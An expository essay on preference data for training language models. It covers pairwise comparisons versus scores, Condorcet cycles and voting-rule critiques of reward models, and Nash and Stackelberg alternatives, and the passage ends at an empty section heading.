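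Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, so a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

### Two people's "7 out of 10"

Scores are hard to use when they come from different people. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers who each score a different conference paper between 0 and 1. One is lenient and never goes below 0.6, while the other is strict and never goes above 0.4. The lenient reviewer's paper gets the higher score whichever paper is better. Correcting for leniency would help if that were the only difference between people's scales, but the differences can be much less regular. One reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might mean the same as another's 0.1 and 0.9. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of a machine learning conference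 in 2012, who tried to correct reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful."

Comparison avoids the problem if the same person judges both items. Suppose a reviewer gives an item of quality x the score f(x), where f is unknown but always rises with x. Then f(x_A) is greater than f(x_B) exactly when A is better than B.

Wang and Shah proved that scores from people with unknown scales can contain useful information beyond their order. In their simplest case, each reviewer scores only one of two papers, assigned at random, so no reviewer's scores put the papers in order. Their method picks the paper with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap g between the scores, for example w = g/(1 + g).

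Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the method picks correctly 71% of the time. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.8, and the method picks correctly 33% of the time. The average is 52%, and it is above 50% for any two scales because both reviewers would score the better paper higher. When one assignment gives the worse paper the higher score, the other puts the better paper ahead by a larger gap, and the method is more likely to pick the higher-scoring paper when the gap is larger.

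So scores contain more information than a ranking, but in this example the extra information adds only two percentage points. Preference collection also differs from this example because one annotator usually sees both responses. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks from their argument because people doing them may give scores that contradict their own rankings, and often find ranking easier and faster.

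### Robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested comparison on simulated robots and Atari video games. They wanted a way to teach behavior that people can recognize but can't demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. Most of their tasks had a true reward, such as the game's score. The researchers could hide this reward from the learning program, called the agent, and use it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done.

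Contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which "better things happen." They could also mark a tie or say that they couldn't tell. The researchers gave them a short description of each task and asked them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The reward model scored each moment, added the scores over each clip, and predicted the choice with the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Training and labeling ran at the same time, so people kept seeing the agent's latest behavior.

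On eight robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on 1,400 choices from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to reward. Depending on the task, human choices ranged from half as efficient as the simulated judge's to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

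The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. With the simulated judge, the agent matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, slowly approached it on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Training on human choices usually worked as well as training on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, however, human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. An agent acting at random seldom passes another car, so it earns little reward to learn from, but people rewarded any progress toward passing one.

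The researchers then made the comparisons themselves to teach behaviors that had no existing reward. With 900 comparisons, in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips. They used 800 to make another robot move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro agent to stay level with other cars.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

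The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this from experience and didn't publish measurements of it. They did test both formats with the simulated judge, which gave either its choice between two clips or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the reward model had trouble predicting them. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. The advantage of comparisons in robotics therefore had nothing to do with human error, though better rescaling of the scores might have removed it.

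The results from human feedback have some weaknesses. Each came from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback on two robotics tasks. The true rewards were much simpler than what people want from a chat assistant. For example, contractors judging one robot only had to prefer the clip in which it moved faster to the right.

Comparison also can't teach an agent about behavior it never tries. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, explains that if an agent explores poorly, its clips look alike and a person's choices between them convey little. To address this, the agent first learned from demonstrations by human experts, then used comparisons to improve on them. Language models get a similar start from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

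### When a choice is worth more than a score

Two scores reveal which item is better, while a choice doesn't reveal either score. But Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that scores contain everything in a choice and more only if people make the same errors in both formats. They tested this on Mechanical Turk with seven tasks, randomly assigning 100 workers per task to compare items or score them. They then converted the scores into choices and counted the errors.

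| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
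| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster on every task and had lower error on all but the taglines. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so for these tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. The difference on the taglines was small, but that task is the most like judging a chatbot's writing, so results from circles and piano notes may not apply to prose.

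Shah and colleagues also worked out when less noisy choices make up for the missing detail. Suppose people make n judgments spread evenly over d items. If the noise in each score has standard deviation σ_c, the best achievable squared error per item, in the worst case, is

σ_c² × d/n

For choices with noise σ, it is

b × σ² × d/n

where b depends on the noise and the range of qualities, but not on the number of items or judgments. Collecting more data reduces both errors at the same rate, so it can't change which format is better. Choices win if bσ² is less than σ_c². Shah and colleagues could only establish upper and lower limits for b, so the exact break-even point remains unknown.

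Suppose two items are nearly equal and the noise follows a bell curve, as in Thurstone's model. A choice between them then retains 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a direct estimate of their difference with the same noise. The choice is as informative as the direct estimate if the variance of its noise is about 36% lower. When the items are further apart, a choice retains less information because its outcome is more predictable.

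The researchers then combined answers from groups of five workers on three tasks. Choices gave more accurate rankings than scores on all three. They also gave more accurate estimates of the quantities themselves for city distances and piano notes, but scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced errors the least. The earlier paper *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) also found that choices gave better estimates when their noise was low enough.

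### Choosing which pairs to compare

People usually complain that comparison wastes effort. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and a choice that goes the same way 99% of the time carries only about 0.08 bits. The practical answer is to choose better pairs. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried this by training three reward models on different samples of the data and asking people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking clips at random.

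Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed the Swiss tournament from chess, where each round pairs players with similar scores so far. Their best version instead picks pairs by estimating how much each result would reveal. The estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item wins. An even match gets 0.25, while a match that one side should win 90% of the time gets 0.09.

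They tested the methods in a simulation with 100 items whose true values they knew, measuring how closely each method's estimates correlated with those values. Their best version of the tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, so the tournament saved about 86% of the comparisons. Comparing every item with every other overtook it only after more than 15,000 comparisons. The disadvantage of a tournament is that each round has to finish before the next can begin, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

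No people or language models took part, and the savings may not carry over to language-model training. With 17,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears in 350 on average, while most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one. Comparing two evenly matched responses also isn't always useful for training a reward model.

In an example from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and two of the sampled responses are "Positive" and "Positive sentiment." A reward model should predict that people will split evenly between them. If p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response, p(1 − p) is then at its maximum, even though the person's choice would provide almost no information. The paper's method instead uses 100 versions of the reward model's final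 layers. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the method selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the versions. In this example, it picked "positive" and "Neutral."

They used this method with a 9-billion-parameter model, updating the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard procedure that used 200,000, all collected before training. Some of this gain came from the continual updates rather than the choice of pairs. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers expect the advantage to reach a thousandfold at a million choices. A larger reward model trained on human feedback made the choices and also judged the final results. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, while those of real annotators are less regular.

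Developers who want to send all their comparisons to annotators in one batch can't wait for such updates. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) suggest cheaply generating many responses to each prompt, then paying people to label only the most informative pairs. They proved upper and lower limits on how far a policy trained with DPO falls short of the best one. The choice of pairs affects both limits through a single matrix, which measures how well the comparisons identify the parameters that matter for the final policy. A developer can therefore choose the whole batch before collecting any labels. In tests that included film reviews and Anthropic's preference data, this method consistently needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

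### Where developers still use comparisons

Developers no longer have to rely on comparisons alone for training after pretraining. A program can check a math answer against the known solution or run tests on code, and developers can use the result directly as the reward. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that simple rules often can't capture more complex preferences. Developers still train reward models on comparisons for those preferences.

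The leading companies keep their methods private, so the best evidence comes from openly released models and research. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI assembled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. In the first stage, people checked a relatively small set of pairs, and AI judges labeled others using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it against the human ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, AI judges and reward models processed tens of millions more without human help.

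The largest of these reward models, with 8 billion parameters, beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. People's contribution was small but important. In a test of one round, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. The quality of the data mattered much more than the amount. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting model, but training on about 290,000 checked pairs was enough to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

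Newer research still uses comparisons, even for reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained only on pairs, about 90,000 of them. About 36,000 came from HelpSteer3, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which people chose between responses and explained their choices. *RightDiff* (November 2026) uses about 109,000 pairs covering general conversation, math and code. These include HelpSteer3 and a dataset whose makers deliberately added bugs to programs, so that the working version is the preferred one. For the final phase of training, the researchers selected 5,000 pairs that their model judged correctly in only two to six out of eight attempts, which is another way to concentrate on informative pairs.

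Comparisons are therefore still common even for tasks with checkable answers. But training on more comparisons doesn't replace the ability to work out the answer. On one benchmark of difficult judgments about knowledge, reasoning, math and code, the best Skywork model scored 83.4, below the 86.2 scored by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

### Convenience or merit

A critic could reply that all this shows only that comparisons are convenient. Developers have large public collections of pairs, and both DPO and the usual reward-model loss require pairs. Lambert describes how developers even turn ratings into comparisons. With UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, they pair the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. Liu and colleagues noted that scoring responses one at a time had proved more effective in other work, but they didn't use it because they couldn't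 get people and AI judges to follow a shared standard.

The last point supports both sides. A developer may use comparisons even when scores might work better, but the reason here was the calibration problem that defenders have always emphasized. If comparison lets people and AI judges contribute to the same dataset without agreeing on what a 7 means, that convenience is a real advantage. Shah and colleagues also found that comparison can be both faster and more accurate, at least for simple judgments.

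But widespread use is weak evidence that comparison is the *best* signal. Most of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used test whether a reward model rates the right response highest among two or more. A high score shows that comparisons are good training for making comparisons, but it is little evidence about whether another kind of feedback would have produced a better assistant for the same money.

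Liu and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the choice itself may not be the most valuable thing annotators contribute. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their work improved the reward model by 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the datasets in the test. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging that particular pair, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI tools to check facts and run code. The comparison format was the same each time, so most of the improvement came from what annotators knew before they chose.

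## The view that one score cannot stand for many people's choices

Two careful annotators can check the same facts and still want different things from an answer about religion, diet or immigration, but a reward model must give that answer one score for both of them. Critics who start from this problem object to developers pooling everyone's choices as if one person had made them. They have little against using comparisons to ask people what they want.

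People who hold this view take their tools mostly from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In these terms, annotators are voters, responses are candidates, and fitting a reward model is a way of counting votes.

### Two small elections

Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three responses to the same prompt. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

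If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal, as they are for any balanced circle, and the model predicts an even split on each pair when the true split is two to one. A tie is at least fair to the three groups. But Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If it contains only the A–B and B–C comparisons, A gets the highest score. If a different pair is missing, the same preferences give B or C the highest score.

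Pooling can also go against the majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer it to A | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share who prefer it to B | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share who prefer it to C | 60% | 100% | – |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.93 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the response that wins a majority against every other. Yet B gets the top score if annotators compare all pairs equally often. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do, and a policy trained hard to maximize these scores would learn to give B.

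This happens because training stops changing the scores when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates. In B's average, its unanimous win over C more than makes up for its loss to A.

Ranking candidates by their average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by this rule. Their proof assumes that the pairs are drawn evenly, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid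 program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less to everyone.

Under the Borda count, B wins in the example only because C is included, even though nobody ranks C first. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. A developer who samples more weak responses like C therefore helps B unintentionally. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the rule can give annotators a reason to lie. If 21 of A's 60 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 59.5% and A would come first.

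B may not be the wrong answer, though. It is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40 people, and some would call B a sensible compromise. The example better supports the narrower complaint that developers who pool choices have adopted a particular voting rule, usually without deciding to, and that the winner under this rule depends on which other responses happen to be in the data.

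### Basic requirements and how training breaks them

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked reward learning against two standard requirements, or axioms, for a voting rule:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one response to another, it must get the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores must produce that ranking.

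In the 60–40 example, the scores violate the second requirement because they put B first, while the majority's choices fit the ranking A, B, C. The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues found that a reward model can violate it when it has to calculate scores from a response's features. They studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The final layer of a typical reward model does the same with the features the language model supplies.

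A simplified version of the construction has two features, length and warmth. Response A has a length of 2 and a warmth of 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. A majority of 60% value length plus twice the warmth, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% care only about brevity and rank them C, B, A. The linear reward that best fits these choices weights length at about 0.27 and warmth at zero.

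Both groups prefer a near-copy of C that is 0.01 shorter and 0.008 warmer to C itself, because the majority gains more from the added warmth than it loses from the reduced length. The reward model scores the near-copy lower than C because its score depends only on length. Adding near-copies of all three responses to the training data doesn't help if they are close enough to the originals, because the loss then depends almost entirely on the large differences that people disagree about rather than the small one they agree about.

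Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with any loss function that has the usual convex shape, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on the majority's choice for each pair, instead of on individual choices, restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No linear rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality.

They therefore designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. It first counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote, which is called its Copeland score. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. Using the rule requires knowing the majority preference on each pair and which preferences are unanimous, so many more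 annotators than usual would have to compare the same pairs. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing methods.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail when linear rewards are replaced with polynomials of any fixed degree or small neural networks of any fixed width. More flexible rewards do need more elaborate counterexamples. Their construction uses four responses for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and fourteen for a cubic one. They also found that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards become Pareto optimal if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and always by the same amount, though these rewards can still contradict the majority.

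The unanimity requirement matters less as the number of voters grows, because large groups are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this and apply the requirement mainly to cases where the voters are a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response that is better on every principle should score higher.

These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, looked for failures in real rankings from 2,710 small elections, in each of which five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. In each trial they sampled 500 elections and fitted a linear reward with 768 features. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences, or 17.5% overall. With their own method, which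 directly penalizes such reversals, the overall rate was 1.4%. The gap shows that a linear reward could follow the majority much more closely than the Bradley–Terry fit did, but because both were measured on the rankings used for fitting, it doesn't show which would do better on new responses.

### The reply: one annotator per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if it breaks such basic rules. They answer that critics have assumed the wrong kind of data. They assume instead that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, because a second opinion on each pair would double the cost of labeling. They also assume that the reward model can give any response any score.

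Every recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%. A response's average win rate depends only on how many other responses it beat, so the Borda count and the Copeland score give the same order. Under these conditions, RLHF always finds the Condorcet winner when there is one, because a response that beats all the others in the data gets the top score. RLHF also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because if the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

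It still fails two other requirements, Pareto optimality and ordinary majority consistency. It fails the first because all three responses get the same score if the three recorded choices form a circle, even though every recorded comparison of A and B favored A. The second requires a response to come first if more than half of the voters rank it first. Xiao and colleagues regard these failures as less serious, since they follow from allowing an individual's choices to be circular.

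A larger difficulty is that the guarantee applies to the recorded choices, which may not match what most people want. In the 60–40 example, suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair. The chance that A wins both its comparisons is 60% × 60%, or 36%. B always beats C and has a 40% chance of beating A, so B comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no response comes first. B is therefore still more likely than A to come first. Reward models also learn from many similar prompts at once, so the 60–40 split appears across the dataset even though no single pair shows it, and the model should again rank responses by Borda count.

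Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental," a result of tight budgets. For developers who can afford several annotators per pair, they recommend replacing the individual choices on each pair with the majority choice before training. This version, which they call Copeland RLHF, satisfies all four requirements if everyone ranks all the responses and the reward model is unrestricted. It would put A first in the 60–40 example, but it counts a 51–49 majority as much as a unanimous one.

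### Do people differ enough for this to matter?

Two large collections of ratings suggest that annotators don't want much the same things. If they did, any sensible way of combining their choices would give similar results.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and US populations. Participants completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. In the opening turn, they saw responses from up to four models and rated each on a sliding scale. The dataset covers 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The models' ranking changed with the raters and the topic,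 so a developer who recruited from one region could have chosen a different model as the best.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, for the AAAI-26 conference) collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The ratings covered toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them 27.9% more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

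Those gaps don't by themselves show that the groups would choose differently between two responses. If men simply gave every response a lower toxicity rating, they would still agree with women about which was worse. More direct evidence comes from training in the same study, where models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Keeping the differing ratings also reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than first settling each case by majority vote. Some disagreement in any such dataset comes from carelessness, but random clicking wouldn't produce consistent differences between groups.

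### How often majorities run in circles

Human annotators can disagree without their choices forming a Condorcet cycle, and how often such cycles occur is largely unknown. Most preference datasets can't reveal them. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and many datasets have only two. When each annotator ranks the responses, as was done for InstructGPT, one person's choices can't form a cycle, so a cycle can appear only if several people judge the same set.

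Pásztor and colleagues found cycles on 57% of prompts, but their voters were five reward models rather than people. They trained one model on each of the five qualities that annotators rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each model cast one vote on every pair of responses. The figure therefore measures conflict between criteria, and the models learned those criteria imperfectly, predicting the order of the human ratings correctly only 59% to 78% of the time. Each prompt also had 20 responses, which makes 1,140 possible sets of three, and a single cycle was enough for a prompt to count.

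Another test set is even less informative about how often cyclic preferences occur naturally. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately builds its set of cyclic preferences by selecting responses whose ratings form a cycle when the criterion changes from one pair to the next.

If three people rank three responses completely at random, the majority's preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more annotators, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Their proof also covers cases in which some rankings are more likely than others. They conclude that a reward model can't fully represent human preferences, because it can reproduce the majority's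 choices only when there is no cycle.

That conclusion depends on treating people's rankings as partly random draws. Real annotators nearly all prefer a relevant answer to gibberish, which rules out many of the cycles that random rankings would create. A cycle among lower-ranked responses also does little harm if the policy never gives those responses. It matters more whether there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others by majority. Liu and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but more slowly. With three annotators, the chance of having one falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses.

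### Replacing the score with a contest

One way to handle cycles is to stop giving responses scores. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one response to the other. These predictions don't have to fit on one scale, so the model can learn that most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a pair also shouldn't depend on which other pairs are in the data.

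Without scores, "the best response" needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues set up a game in which two policies each try to produce the response that people prefer. They look for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. When both players use such a policy, the game is in Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If there are three responses, and each beats one of the others and loses to the other by the same margin, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

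Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium in repeated rounds:

1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. An opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that people would prefer the policy's response.
4. The policy becomes more likely to give that response if the chance is above 50% and less likely if it is below, with the usual KL penalty.

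The blended opponent takes less memory than similar methods, which need to store past policies. Munos and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the latest policy gets steadily closer to the equilibrium of the penalized game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends such guarantees to a more realistic kind of policy and adds a step to stabilize training.

In a summarization test judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. The result depended heavily on the opponent used in training. A version trained against an equal blend of the current and starting models only tied with RLHF, and one trained against a blend that was three-quarters starting model won 28% of the time. Munos and colleagues say they meant to show how the method works, not that it is superior.

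*Stackelberg learning*, proposed by Pásztor and colleagues, has the two players move in turn. A Leader answers the prompt. A Follower then sees the prompt and the answer, and tries to write a response people would prefer. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on, and the Follower learns to improve them. In practice one language model plays both parts, and it acts as the Follower when instructed to improve the previous answer. The Follower's part of the training carries more weight so that the Follower adapts faster than the Leader.

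This arrangement suits a user who can ask for another try. In the cycle with three equal groups, the Follower always gives the response that beats the last one, so three answers cover all three responses and every user sees their favorite. Three independent draws from the Nash policy include a given user's favorite only 70% of the time.

The methods can give quite different answers for the same people. The table assumes no KL penalty and the same number of comparisons for every pair.

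| Rankings in the population | Pooled scores | Nash learning | Stackelberg Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a third each | Three-way tie | A, B and C, a third each | Any of the three |
| 60% A-B-C, 40% B-C-A | B | A | A |
| 40% A-B-C, 30% B-C-A, 30% C-A-B | A | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% | A |

Munos and colleagues present Nash learning as a better match for diverse preferences, partly because a small change in the population changes its mixture of responses only slightly, whereas the top-scoring response can change completely. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that it can preserve minority views. It does so only as a side effect, because the equilibrium is a strategy for not losing comparisons. Liu and colleagues also proved that it mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the second row, A is the Condorcet winner, so the policy always gives A, even though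 A is the last choice of 40% of people. Even when the policy mixes responses, their shares aren't proportional to support. In the third row, B and C are each the favorite of 30% of people, but the policy gives C twice as often as B.

Stackelberg learning has some experimental support. Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters, using the votes of the five quality models as feedback. The evaluation used the same votes and no human judges. The Leader tied with a Nash-trained model and beat an RLHF-trained one 61% of the time. The Follower's revised answers beat the Nash model's 59% of the time and the RLHF model's 66%. Part of the Follower's advantage came from having a second attempt, though the models trained with other methods mostly failed to improve their own answers when asked.

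The results with an 8-billion-parameter model were mixed. The Follower won 44.6% of comparisons on a chat benchmark that corrects for length, while a DPO model trained from the same starting point won 33.4%. On a test of following exact instructions, the Follower scored 61.9% and the DPO model scored 75.2%. Neither experiment isolates the benefit of handling cycles, so the gains may have come from other parts of the training.

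### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep the scores and record how much people disagree about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differences between annotators as one case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Another is the question annotators were asked. Once a developer merges Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the input doesn't show which question each choice answered.

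One test of the effect used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, the reward model compared a safe response with a harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25% of the time. The harmlessness model was not useful by itself because it did no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers.

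Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. The reward model outputs either an average and a spread or a probability for each of several fixed scores. A response that is very helpful but dangerous gets a wide range, because some choices in the data favor such responses and others reject them. The developer can then judge responses by the bottom of the range. With the fixed-score version, this cut the preference for harmful responses to 13%, while accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging by the average instead would have raised the preference for harmful responses to 32%. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed responses, which is reasonable for dangerous requests but could make a model bland on subjects where people merely have different tastes.

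Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) go further in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* and train a set of reward models, each of which leads to a different policy. The set should be calibrated to the split of opinion, so that if 60% of annotators prefer A to B, reward models with 60% of the total weight score A higher. In the 60–40 example, two reward models are enough, one with 60% of the weight that ranks the responses A, B, C and one with 40% that ranks them B, C, A. Three equally weighted reward models reproduce the Condorcet cycle exactly, even though no single model's ranking contains a cycle.

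The method requires data only on how opinion divided on each pair, not on who made each choice or which groups people belong to. Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set can represent a varied population accurately, and their experiments produced better-calibrated sets. Better calibration means that the set reflects the annotators' disagreements more faithfully, but it doesn't show that users are happier with the resulting policies. A developer still has to decide which policy should answer which user.

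Measuring the split directly takes several annotators per pair, and even a perfectly measured split may not show which response is the best compromise. If people divide evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C, half of them might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. B is then everyone's second choice and an obvious compromise. But the splits would be the same if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, which would make C the compromise.

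## The view that a choice leaves out how much it matters

Some researchers think pairwise choices are the wrong kind of data, even if they all come from one annotator and never contradict one another. A choice is ordinal feedback, which shows which response is better but not by how much. Training often improves some responses at the expense of others. To decide whether such a trade is worthwhile, a developer needs cardinal feedback, which also shows the size of each difference.

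In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) support this view with a proof, a new dataset and three experiments. Their example compares two models on three prompts. One prompt asks for medical advice, and only Model A avoids a dangerous invented claim. On the other two, Model B's writing is slightly better, so Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 points and each gain in style is worth 0.2, Model A is better by 99.6 points.

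A developer wouldn't face this dilemma if training could improve every response at once. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through an ordinary DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them rose, even though the average loss fell. They conclude that training already improves responses to some prompts at the expense of others, without any information about which trades are good. Some of the increases may instead come from annotators' careless choices, which should become harder to predict as the model improves.

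### Why more choices don't help

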